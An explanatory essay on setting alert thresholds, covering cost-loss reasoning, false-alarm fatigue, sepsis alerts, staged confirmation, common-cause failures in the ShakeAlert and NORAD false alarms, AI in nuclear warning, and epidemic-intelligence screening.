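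The wider literature supports this, but before-and-after studies can overstate the benefit of alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined four English hospital groups with 718,000 patients in all and found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced sepsis screening. Mortality had already been falling, though, and once the researchers allowed for that trend, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups with screening tools.

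### The best threshold when false alarms cost credibility

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) extends the cost-loss rule to include people's willingness to respond to alerts. In its example, based on Aesop's fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they answer a cry, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 60/600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

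Let t be the probability at which forecasters issue a warning, c the cost-loss ratio C/A, and q the compliance rate, the share of warnings that people act on. Roulston and Smith first assume that forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a forecast of 90% is as common as one of 10%. The average cost, as a fraction of A, is then

J = 1/2 + q × c × (1 − t) − q × (1 − t²)/2

The first term is the loss if nobody ever acted, the second is the cost of acting on warnings, and the third is the loss that acting prevents. If the compliance rate q is fixed, J is lowest at t = c, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule. A fixed compliance rate therefore reduces the value of the warnings but does not change the best threshold.

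The result changes if compliance depends on false alarms. With evenly spread forecasts, the share of warnings that prove false is (1 − t)/2, so a lower threshold means more false alarms and presumably less compliance. The simplest assumption is q = t, which means that everybody responds if warnings come only when the event is certain, and nobody responds if warnings are constant. Substituting t for q and setting the derivative of J to zero gives 3t² − 4ct + 2c − 1 = 0, and the solution that minimises the cost is

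t* = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3

When acting costs very little, c is close to zero and t* is close to 1/√3, or about 58%. For the ministry's ratio of 4%, t* is also 58%, and for a ratio of 50% it is 67%.

The best threshold is 58% even though responding costs nothing, which would normally call for a very low threshold. The reason is that false warnings make people less likely to respond to later ones. The compliance rate equals the threshold, t, and the share of losses that occur when the forecast is above the threshold is 1 − t², so warnings avert t(1 − t²) of all losses. A threshold of 4% covers almost all losses, but only 4% of people respond, so warnings avert 4% of the damage. At 90%, compliance is 90%, but warnings cover only 19% of losses and avert 17%. At 58%, warnings cover two-thirds of losses and 58% of people respond, which averts 38%, the most any threshold can achieve. The other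 62% of losses still occur because the public doesn't fully trust the warnings.

Both assumptions are extreme. An even spread of forecasts means the event happens half the time, and q = t makes people very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith therefore try a second version, in which high-probability forecasts are rarer and q = t^λ. The exponent λ measures intolerance, and λ = 0 means people always comply. For a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold helps most when events are common and λ is about 0.2. The best threshold is then about 30%. Using it instead of 1% raises modelled compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the expected cost by more than half.

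For rare events and very intolerant people, the best threshold is much higher, but raising it saves less than 5%. These people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely issue. The first version of the model seems to justify the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. In the second version, 60% is the best choice only if the public is quite intolerant, and even then the gain is small.

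The formula for compliance is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say the true relationship is poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours. They may also remember only recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change from month to month. Forecasters can avoid guessing at these effects by publishing the probability and letting people decide for themselves, as the airports and farmers Ambühl describes could.

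### Whether the public stops listening

American tornado warnings can be used to test whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, because most are false alarms and the false alarm ratio varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries with the recent false alarm ratio in the area. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These estimates are consistent with people ignoring warnings after false alarms, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

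Survey results are weaker and less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, so it is hard to say how false alarms influenced them.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. However, people answering surveys may report what they think they should have done.

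If the later survey is right, λ is close to zero for tornadoes, and the best threshold is close to the plain cost-loss ratio. Forecasters would then gain little public trust by issuing fewer warnings, and they would miss more tornadoes. This is a reason to doubt the value of the Weather Service's apparent move to a higher threshold after 2011.

Findings about tornado warnings shouldn't be applied to a hospital ward or a security desk. A household hears a few warnings a year, and sheltering for half an hour interrupts little. A nurse may see dozens of alerts in a shift while also caring for patients who need attention right away. Even a nurse who fully trusts the software can run out of time to answer them, and raising the threshold helps with that whether or not it increases trust.

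### Capping the number of alerts

The most direct remedy is to raise the threshold until staff have time to answer the expected number of alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that required its model to find 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of arrival, with no more than 15 false alerts a day. The researchers built the model on 132,748 visits and tested it on 93,733 later ones, where it had a sensitivity of 76.4% and a false positive rate of 4.7%.

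At about 206 visits a day, that is roughly ten false alerts. The department was below both its cap and its sensitivity target, so it could probably have lowered the threshold slightly and caught a few more patients. Even within the cap, only about one alert in 16 would have been real if sepsis was as rare as in the data used to build the model.

Limiting alerts means missing some cases, but sending more alerts than staff can review can mean missing more. A threshold of 9 would have newly flagged about 250 patients a day across the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and the stricter threshold about 104. If staff have time for 104 reviews a day, the stricter threshold lets them review every flagged patient and find 60% of sepsis cases. With a threshold of 9, they would review 104 of the 250 in no particular order and find about 34%, although the model flags 82% of cases at that threshold.

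The threshold should be set so that the number of alerts stays within the cap. If the software instead stopped alerting after the tenth alert of a shift, it would miss the patients who deteriorated last, however ill they were.

### Ranked lists instead of alarms

A ranked list puts every patient in order of score, and staff work down from the top as far as time allows. The effective threshold then moves with the workload, so on a quiet night staff reach patients whom a fixed threshold would have left out. In the Mass General Brigham example, a list would find at least as many cases as the 60% setting, and nobody would have to predict the number of patients.

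Wong and colleagues similarly suggest using the second Epic model to add flagged patients to a sepsis watchlist. Over a whole hospital stay, there are four to eight flagged patients for each real case, which is far more manageable than 21 to 35 alerts per case.

Patients flagged on a list have to wait until somebody reviews it. If a team reviews the list every four hours, a patient whose score jumps just after a review waits four hours, and the average wait is two. The median lead time was 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham at the looser threshold and 1.9 hours at Emory, so a four-hourly review at Emory would come too late for about half of the patients the model catches. A list suits slow-moving problems, or it can run alongside an alarm with a very high threshold for patients who can't wait.

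### Sending alerts to a dedicated team

Another remedy is to keep the same number of alerts but change who receives them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. For 285 of them, the hospital combined a warning flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

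The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the flag, since pharmacists prepare the drug, but the trial tested the two together. In a second randomised trial from the same review, staff at a hospital in Thailand received real-time alerts from a machine-learning model. The share of patients who had antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

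Routing alerts to a specialist team reduces the staff time spent on each false alert, though it doesn't make the alerts more accurate. A specialist who reviews alerts all day does so faster than a nurse who has to leave a patient. By the cost-loss rule, a quicker review justifies a lower threshold, which means fewer misses. That benefit is lost if the team works only in the daytime or has to reach the bedside doctor by phone. A remote reviewer also can't see the patient as the nurse can, and may dismiss a real alert because the recorded numbers look normal. The team can also suffer from alarm fatigue, so its size has to match the number of alerts.

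### Suppressing repeats

A model that scores patients every 15 minutes can alert up to 32 times in eight hours for the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule substantially cut the total number of alerts at all four health systems, but the share that proved correct stayed low because silencing removes repeats of both true and false alerts.

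This rule poses the greatest risk to patients who get a false alert and then develop sepsis. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, when many patients look ill for other reasons. Suppose a patient arrives with a broken hip, triggers an alert because of pain and a racing heart, and develops an infection five hours later. The nurse has already dismissed the first alert, so the software will not raise another for three more hours, which is longer than the median lead time at Emory. A hospital can reduce this risk by letting the software alert again early if the score climbs well above the level the nurse dismissed, though this will produce some extra alerts.

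## Confirming an alert before the costliest response

So far the ministry has only had to decide whether to send a $20,000 team, but some outbreaks call for a stronger response. Suppose it can also close a district's schools, markets and bus routes for two weeks at a cost of $1 million, which averts a further $2 million in losses if the outbreak is real. The cost-loss ratio is then 50% for a closure and 4% for a team, so no single threshold suits both. A 4% threshold would close many districts that had no outbreak, while a 50% threshold would keep teams at home as real outbreaks spread.

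### A threshold for each step

In a staged response, the ministry takes cheap steps on weak evidence and expensive ones only on strong evidence. The response could have three stages.

| Step | Cost | Worth taking above | What triggers it | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the district's clinics | $50 | 0.01% | A score above the loose threshold | 265 |
| Send a team to investigate and take samples | $20,000 | 4% | A score above the strict threshold | 9 |
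| Close the district | $1 million | 50% | A positive laboratory test on the samples | 4 |

The early steps also provide evidence for deciding whether to take the last one. A phone call may show that a clinic entered the same cases twice, and the team brings back samples for the laboratory. WHO's guidance for outbreak agencies includes similar screening stages.

Whether the ministry can undo a step also matters. It can recall a team the same day and lose only the cost of the trip, but it can't give shopkeepers back two weeks of trade.

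### How much a second test adds

At the strict setting, the detector raises about nine alerts a year, and 41% of them are real. That is below 50%, so the ministry shouldn't close a district on an alert alone. Closing a district after every alert would cost $8.8 million a year and avert $7.3 million in losses.

Suppose the laboratory test detects 95% of real outbreaks and has a false positive rate of 2%. The year's alerts consist of about 3.6 real outbreaks and 5.2 false alarms, so the odds that an alert is real are 0.7 to 1. A positive result is 47.5 times as likely in a real outbreak as in a false alarm (95% divided by 2%), so it raises the odds to 33 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 5/98, lowering them to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3.5%. The ministry should close the district after a positive result. After a negative one, it can bring its team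 home, because 3.5% is below even the 4% threshold for sending it.

Closing a district only after a positive test saves about $3.4 million a year and causes one needless closure per decade. Without the test, the ministry's best policy is never to close a district, which saves nothing. The test is therefore worth up to $380,000 per alert.

A test has value only if its result could change the decision. With these error rates, a positive result can't raise the probability that an alert is real above 50% if it started below about 2%, and a negative result can't lower it below 50% if it started above about 95%. The 48 alerts that the middle setting adds are real about 2% of the time, so a positive test would raise their probability to only about 50%. Testing each one would be worth only about $1,100.

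### When one fault fools both tests

The 97% figure assumes that the detector and the test make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the detector counts positive results from a regional laboratory, where contaminated chemicals cause half of the detector's false alarms. If the ministry sends its samples to the same laboratory, the test will come back positive for all of those false alarms too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards.

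The test still confirms about 3.5 real outbreaks a year, but it also confirms the 2.6 false alarms that the contamination caused, so only 57% of positive results are now correct. The ministry would needlessly close two or three districts a year instead of one a decade, and the saving from the test would fall from $3.4 million to $0.8 million.

Repeating the test doesn't help, because the contaminated chemicals give the same wrong result each time. After two positive results from that laboratory, the probability of an outbreak is only about 56%. A much less accurate test at a different laboratory would do better. If it caught 80% of real outbreaks, had a false positive rate of 10% and didn't share the fault, a positive result would raise the probability from 41% to 85%. Before comparing the accuracy of confirmatory tests, the ministry should find out what each one shares with the detector,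 such as a laboratory, a data feed or a piece of software.

### The ShakeAlert false alert

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system, failed in this way on 4 December 2025. It detects earthquakes with ground sensors and warns people farther away before the shaking reaches them. It has nearly 1,700 stations of its own in California, Oregon and Washington and also uses data from neighbouring states, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025).

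ShakeAlert's software sends alerts without human approval. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explains in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that it needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it sends an alert. This rule keeps a single faulty sensor from triggering one. A lorry or a building site may also shake one sensor but is unlikely to shake four at that spacing.

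Just after 8 a.m., the software classified readings from five stations near the California-Nevada border as a magnitude 5.9 earthquake close to Dayton, Nevada. There was no earthquake. Phones as far away as San Francisco received instructions to take cover. The alerts went out through the federal emergency message system, the phones' own operating systems and MyShake, an app that four million Californians have downloaded. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'* says that at least one television station reported the quake. After the alert went out, staff on watch checked the data, saw that the alert was false and removed the event from the USGS website.

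USGS traced the five readings to three problems in a preliminary account published the following month, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three stations gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise, which is common at such stations but rarely strong enough to matter. A scientist who works on the system told Graff that the software should have discarded the bad data.

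Five stations were enough to satisfy the rule, but if the three with the communications fault count as one, only three independent readings remain, fewer than the rule requires. Shared faults make simultaneous false readings far more likely. Suppose each of four stations has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. If the stations are independent, the chance that all four are wrong together is one in a trillion. If a single fault with the same one-in-1,000 chance can affect three of them, all four will be wrong whenever that fault coincides with a false reading at the fourth, and the chance rises to about one in a million.

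Five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to USGS to ask what safeguards validate unusual readings before a public alert. The agency has since said that its safeguards were insufficient and that it will change how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. Operators also temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the false alert. Counting stations that share a link as one station would address the main cause, but it could delay or prevent alerts for real earthquakes where stations are sparse.

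### Checking in a few seconds

ShakeAlert's staff can't check each alert before it goes out. In a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in California, the longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking was between 5 and 55 seconds, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. Even an automated check uses some of that time. The fastest earthquake waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second, so waiting for them to reach a station 20 kilometres farther out takes about three seconds, most of a five-second warning.

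ShakeAlert can alert on limited evidence because taking cover unnecessarily takes a person only a minute or so. The false alert in December was the first with no earthquake behind it, compared with more than 170 real alerts since 2019. The system also delivers alerts wherever it expects even "weak" shaking, so in June 2026 people in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts for a distant earthquake that they barely felt, as ABC7's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains. A factory that shuts down its machinery automatically could use the same data with a higher threshold and wait for data from two or three more stations.

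### Two kinds of sensor for nuclear warning

Nuclear early warning is the extreme case, because nobody can undo a retaliatory strike and officers have only minutes to check a warning. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe a system that relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile some minutes later. Other heat sources can cause a false satellite alert, and a falling piece of an old rocket can cause a false radar alert, but the same object is unlikely to cause both.

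Officers assessed warnings in three levels of conference call. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They convened the next level, a threat assessment conference, only four times. It brings in senior commanders and can lead to some forces being moved out of danger. They never convened the third level, which includes the president.

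On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass attack entered the live system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that interprets the sensor data. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, on what followed. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. phone call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he planned to call the president, a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. By the time the alarm ended, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board.

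On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command centres in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, saw 2 missiles on its display and then 200, and ordered crews to start their engines. But its officers also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, and that data showed no launches. Different centres were also seeing different numbers, which would be odd in a real attack.

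Several screens in different places showed an attack, but they all displayed data from NORAD, so together they were no stronger evidence than one screen. Each alarm ended because of data from sensors that the fault couldn't affect. Forden, Podvig and Postol point out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the most important function of America's warning satellites has been to assure leaders that nobody has launched missiles.

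NORAD changed the format of its test messages and began monitoring what it sent out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also got a separate $16 million test site to keep test data out of the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor.

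Hart and Goldwater defend the order to start the bombers' engines as a prudent early step, because the aircraft had only minutes to escape and the order did not commit them to an attack. They conclude that the United States was not close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Even a step that one side can reverse may alarm the other. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Planners weighing a reversible step should therefore consider what an opponent might do on seeing it.

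### Waiting for proof of an attack

The Soviet Union required much stronger confirmation before a launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how an alarm went up through the military to the country's leaders, who could then issue a preliminary command. This command made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything, and the threshold for issuing it was not especially high. The military then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders could order a launch.

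On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. In the procedure Podvig describes, the alarm could have started the sequence of decisions, but several stages lay between it and a launch, so popular accounts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may overstate his role. Historians know about such incidents mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, so the details are uncertain.

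A country can wait this long only if it can still retaliate after being hit. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, enough to destroy 80 targets. Soviet radars would also have detected missiles too late for a safe launch on warning alone. Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data about a missile launch, but Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

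The ministry could also stock medicine in every district in advance, so that an outbreak would do less damage during the days before a test result arrived.

### AI in the warning centre

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses using AI in American nuclear warning. A model could compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. But a model may detect a launch correctly without accounting for the political situation, and officers may rely on it too heavily.

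Combining the data could also make having two kinds of sensor less useful, because their readings might no longer be independent. If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in the model can affect how it interprets both. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises a related problem. In 1980, officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though the sensors showed no attack. If an AI system had produced that display, a call to NORAD might not have settled the question, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. A warning centre can reduce both risks by displaying the separate sensor readings beside the model's assessment.

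### What staging costs

An outbreak grows while the ministry waits for laboratory confirmation. If the delay cuts the losses a closure averts from $2 million to $1.5 million, the value of the test halves to about $1.6 million a year. The threshold for closing also rises from 50% to 67%, so a positive result from the contaminated laboratory, at 57%, would no longer justify a closure.

The ministry can sometimes avoid the delay by closing a district provisionally while the laboratory checks the alert. One day of a two-week closure costs about $71,000. With a 41% chance that the outbreak is real, a one-day closure is worthwhile if a day's delay would add more than about $170,000 to the damage from a real outbreak. Starting the bombers' engines in 1980 similarly allowed time for checking.

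Checks can also cancel real alerts. The laboratory test misses 5% of real outbreaks, so the detector and test together catch 66.5% of outbreaks, compared with 70% for the detector alone. Three such checks in a row, with independent errors, would reduce the share caught to 60%. The ministry can limit the harm by watching a district after a negative result and testing again if cases keep rising. When it cancels an alert, it also has to tell everyone who acted on it. At one American school, police still responded to a gun alert after reviewers had cancelled it.

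People may be most likely to cancel a real alert just after a false one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. By 6 June 1980, officers knew the system was producing false warnings, which would have made a real one easier to dismiss.

Staff can also carry out the checks but ignore the results. On 3 June 1980, NORAD reported no launches within three minutes of the first warning, and at 2:40 a.m. it judged the data to be false. At 2:49, the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. Hart and Goldwater say the officer called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this explanation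 too generous and suggests that checklists were driving the response. Three days later, bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference call on that incident ended.

That account suggests it might have helped if the checklist had let officers record that they didn't trust the display. The ministry's closure procedure could include a similar option for results that make no sense, and name the official who can then stop the closure.

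## Thresholds in outbreak detection

The invented ministry monitors case counts, the same kind of data that the EARS and Farrington methods use. A case enters the count only after a doctor recognises the disease and reports it, and comparing this week with past weeks helps little when a disease is new to a district. Health agencies therefore also search news stories, social media posts and official bulletins for accounts of unusual illness, a practice known as epidemic intelligence. Software collects and sorts the reports, and analysts decide which to check, pass on or drop.

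Many agencies use the same software, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed. Togami, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that it covers more than 13,000 sources in several languages and collects new items almost as soon as they appear. Fanelli, Schnitzler and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*, put the number of sources at around 15,000. The software tags each item with the places it mentions and with any of more than 600 categories, such as diseases. Each agency sets up a "board", a saved filter that shows its analysts only the sources, countries or categories they have chosen.

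### From 666,000 items to four events

WHO's own analysts scan open sources every week. The figures below, from WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026), cover 15 to 21 June 2026.

| Step | Number | What an item needs to get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals screened | about 666,000 | To be in a source that WHO monitors |
| Categorised for detailed assessment | 36 | To meet WHO's "assessment thresholds" |
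| Unique signals | 33 | Not to repeat another signal |
| Escalated | 23 | To need operational attention |
| New events verified | 4 | Confirmation that the event is real |

A "raw signal" here seems to be any item that WHO's monitoring collects, a much broader category than the "signal" in WHO's guidance for emergencies. About one in 18,500 raw signals reached the second step. At five seconds each, reading the week's items would take 925 hours, or a full week's work for 23 people, so software presumably removes or merges most of them before anyone reads them. The most selective threshold in the sequence is probably a setting in that filter. WHO does not define its assessment thresholds in the Record, so outsiders can't judge whether they are too strict.

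Escalation seems to be a human judgement. That week's new signals included cholera, an undiagnosed disease in Africa, seals killed by bird flu, contaminated infant formula and a missing radioactive source, and it is hard to imagine one score that could rank them all.

Analysts may have first noticed some of the four verified events in earlier weeks, so dividing four by 23 would not give a positive predictive value. We also can't calculate sensitivity from these figures, because nobody knows how many real events were among the 665,964 items that went no further.

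### A threshold made of words

Officers at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, use five written criteria to decide which foreign events matter to Germany. A report qualifies if it meets any one of them. Four come from the International Health Regulations, the global rules on outbreaks: the event has a public health impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The fifth is high media interest in Germany. The officer on duty checks a qualifying report against official sources and presents it at a daily meeting, where the team decides whether to include the event in its reports to the health ministry.

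Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, tested this process over two working weeks in July 2023. The duty officer screened the team's usual EIOS board, which covered 56 sources, while an evaluator screened a board with more than 1,000. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| Board | Articles to screen | Signals on the board the same day | Articles per signal |
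|---|---|---|---|
| 56 sources | 1,138 | 15 of 20 | 76 |
| More than 1,000 sources | 35,546 | 16 of 20 | 2,222 |

The larger board had 34,408 more articles than the smaller one and one more signal. At ten seconds an article, an officer would need almost ten hours a day to screen the larger board, compared with 19 minutes for the smaller one. Of the 19 signals on the larger board, seven reached the smaller board a day or two later.

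A lower threshold is justified only if the added alerts are worth the extra work. Here, one more signal would take about 96 hours of reading, which usually wouldn't be worthwhile. Between February and August 2023 the team reported 223 signals, and a weekly national teleconference of health authorities discussed only 27 of them. The first news of a pandemic would justify far more than 96 hours of reading, but it is very unlikely to appear in two weeks in July.

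The four signals missing from both boards on the day came through restricted official channels, such as the European Union's warning system for governments, so no filter setting on public sources would have caught them in time.

The researchers treated a signal as a real event only if the team itself had reported it, so an event that everybody missed could not count against either board. They expect that a different standard would have given a lower sensitivity. They also counted a signal as captured if any article on the board mentioned it, whether or not an officer noticed. The percentages therefore measure only the sources' coverage, and the researchers concede that what the team detects sometimes depends on who is on duty. Teleconference participants also discussed nine international signals that the team had not reported, which hints at what the team missed, although the organisers use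 their own criteria.

Sensitivity can also fall when sources stop supplying articles, even if the threshold stays the same. When the evaluators checked the team's 56 sources in December 2023, only 35 were active. EIOS had marked five of the others as inactive but still listed the remaining 16 as normal, although they were supplying no articles.

### Testing against somebody else's list

Published evaluations of EIOS are rare. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found only a few, including a 2025 study of early detection in WHO's African region.

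Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, report that staff at South Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles between June and October 2023, or one for every 235 articles. The agency compared these events with WHO's announcements and had found eight of them before WHO listed them, on average 20 days earlier (range 5 to 41). This shows that open sources can be faster than official notices, but a count of early finds doesn't show what share of events the agency missed.

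The results look much worse when the software is tested against a list of known outbreaks. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) tested EIOS and HealthMap, another system that scans online reports, against 238 influenza outbreaks in 24 countries. Only 22 outbreaks (9%) were detected within two weeks of their start, before or after. EIOS made no timely detection in 19 of the countries, and HealthMap made none in 12. Both did far better without the time limit, and EIOS eventually detected every outbreak in nine countries. But in 15 countries, its detections typically came more than halfway through the outbreak, when health officials probably already knew about it.

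Influenza is hard to detect with software that monitors the news because it returns every year, so journalists have little reason to report the first cases. A cluster of unexplained deaths would be reported anywhere. The 9% therefore probably understates how well these systems detect new diseases. Much of the gap between 9% and the German 80% must also come from how detection was measured, since one study counted outbreaks on an outside list and the other counted events the team already knew about.

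### A threshold tied to positive predictive value

Other systems turn open-source data into a number and set an ordinary threshold on it. In *An Open-Source Data Driven Hybrid Modeling System for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use models to combine official bulletins, search-engine queries, social media posts, travel patterns, weather and virus genomes into a single early-warning score. They piloted the system in China on COVID-19 and a tick-borne fever, and chose a threshold at which at least 70% of alerts should prove correct.

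An event in this study counted as real if officials later confirmed it. The system caught 30 of the 36 real events and raised nine false alerts, for a sensitivity of 83.3% and a positive predictive value of 76.9%. The median alert came 9.3 days before official confirmation, although the published timeline shows a lead of zero weeks for four of the 30. With so few events, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92% and the true positive predictive value from 62% to 87%, so the system may not meet its own 70% floor.

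The researchers trace most of the false alerts to brief anomalies that never became confirmed events. Some of these may have been small outbreaks that ended before anybody tested for them.

A 70% floor is very strict for a first alert, far above the yield of China's hand, foot and mouth disease warnings. Under the cost-loss rule, an alert has to be 70% reliable only if the response costs 70% of what it saves. That might be true of closing a district, but the researchers have in mind measures such as targeted screening, which probably cost much less. A lower floor might have caught some of the six missed events with a few more phone calls.

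A floor does have one advantage over a fixed false-alarm budget, which is that the threshold can fall when outbreaks become more common. Each score is then more likely to indicate a real outbreak, so a lower threshold still satisfies the 70% rule. This works only if someone keeps recalculating the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needs regular recalibration.

### Ranking the data instead of sending alerts

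The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects public health data from across the United States, stopped relying on alerts, and its reviewers went back to looking through charts by hand. They look for outbreaks and reporting errors in up to five million data points a day. When Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several standard alerting systems for *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, they got tens of thousands of alerts, far more than the group's three reviewers could read. A reviewer who had opened a run of uninteresting alerts also could not tell whether it was a quiet day or the thresholds were wrong.

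In the new system, a model scores every data point by how far it departs from what recent data would predict, then ranks the data streams. A reviewer opens the top row, compares its graph with those of neighbouring areas, and records the type and severity of the event or marks it as a non-event. The reviewer then moves down the list until the remaining rows no longer seem worth reviewing. Over three months, the team added filters, a map of high scores, and a display of how scores change as agencies revise their data.

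Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had with the manual charts, and up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. Joshi and colleagues summarise this as a gain over traditional alerts, but they measured it against the charts. The gain over an earlier, simpler ranked list was fivefold. Reviewers also had weeks of practice with each version before using the next, which may explain part of the improvement.

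In this evaluation, an event was anything a reviewer recorded, including data errors. The team rechecked the reviewers' notes on wider patterns, such as a run of respiratory illness across Puerto Rico, and found that they matched notable public health events. It could not count misses because it had no independent record of outbreaks. Joshi and colleagues think misses are much more common than wrong classifications, because nobody reads the whole list.

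A ranked list therefore still has a threshold, the row where the reviewer stops. As with the hospital watchlists, this threshold can move with the day's workload. But a few dull rows near the top can lead the reviewer to stop early and miss a real outbreak lower down. The health departments that Delphi consulted were similarly worried that a model might overlook sparsely populated areas, where even a serious outbreak adds only a few cases.

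### How the 2026 Ebola outbreak began

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire strain that caused most of the country's earlier outbreaks. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Congo's health authorities have more experience with Ebola than any others, yet they already had 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths on the day of the declaration, according to WHO's first notice on the outbreak (WHO, 2026).

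Ebola had probably been spreading in Congo for about three months before the outbreak was declared. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026), in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, report that genetic sequencing dates the start to February and that doctors mistook some early cases for malaria and typhoid. American researchers who reconstructed the early spread also found it plausible that the virus passed from an animal to a person in mid to late February.

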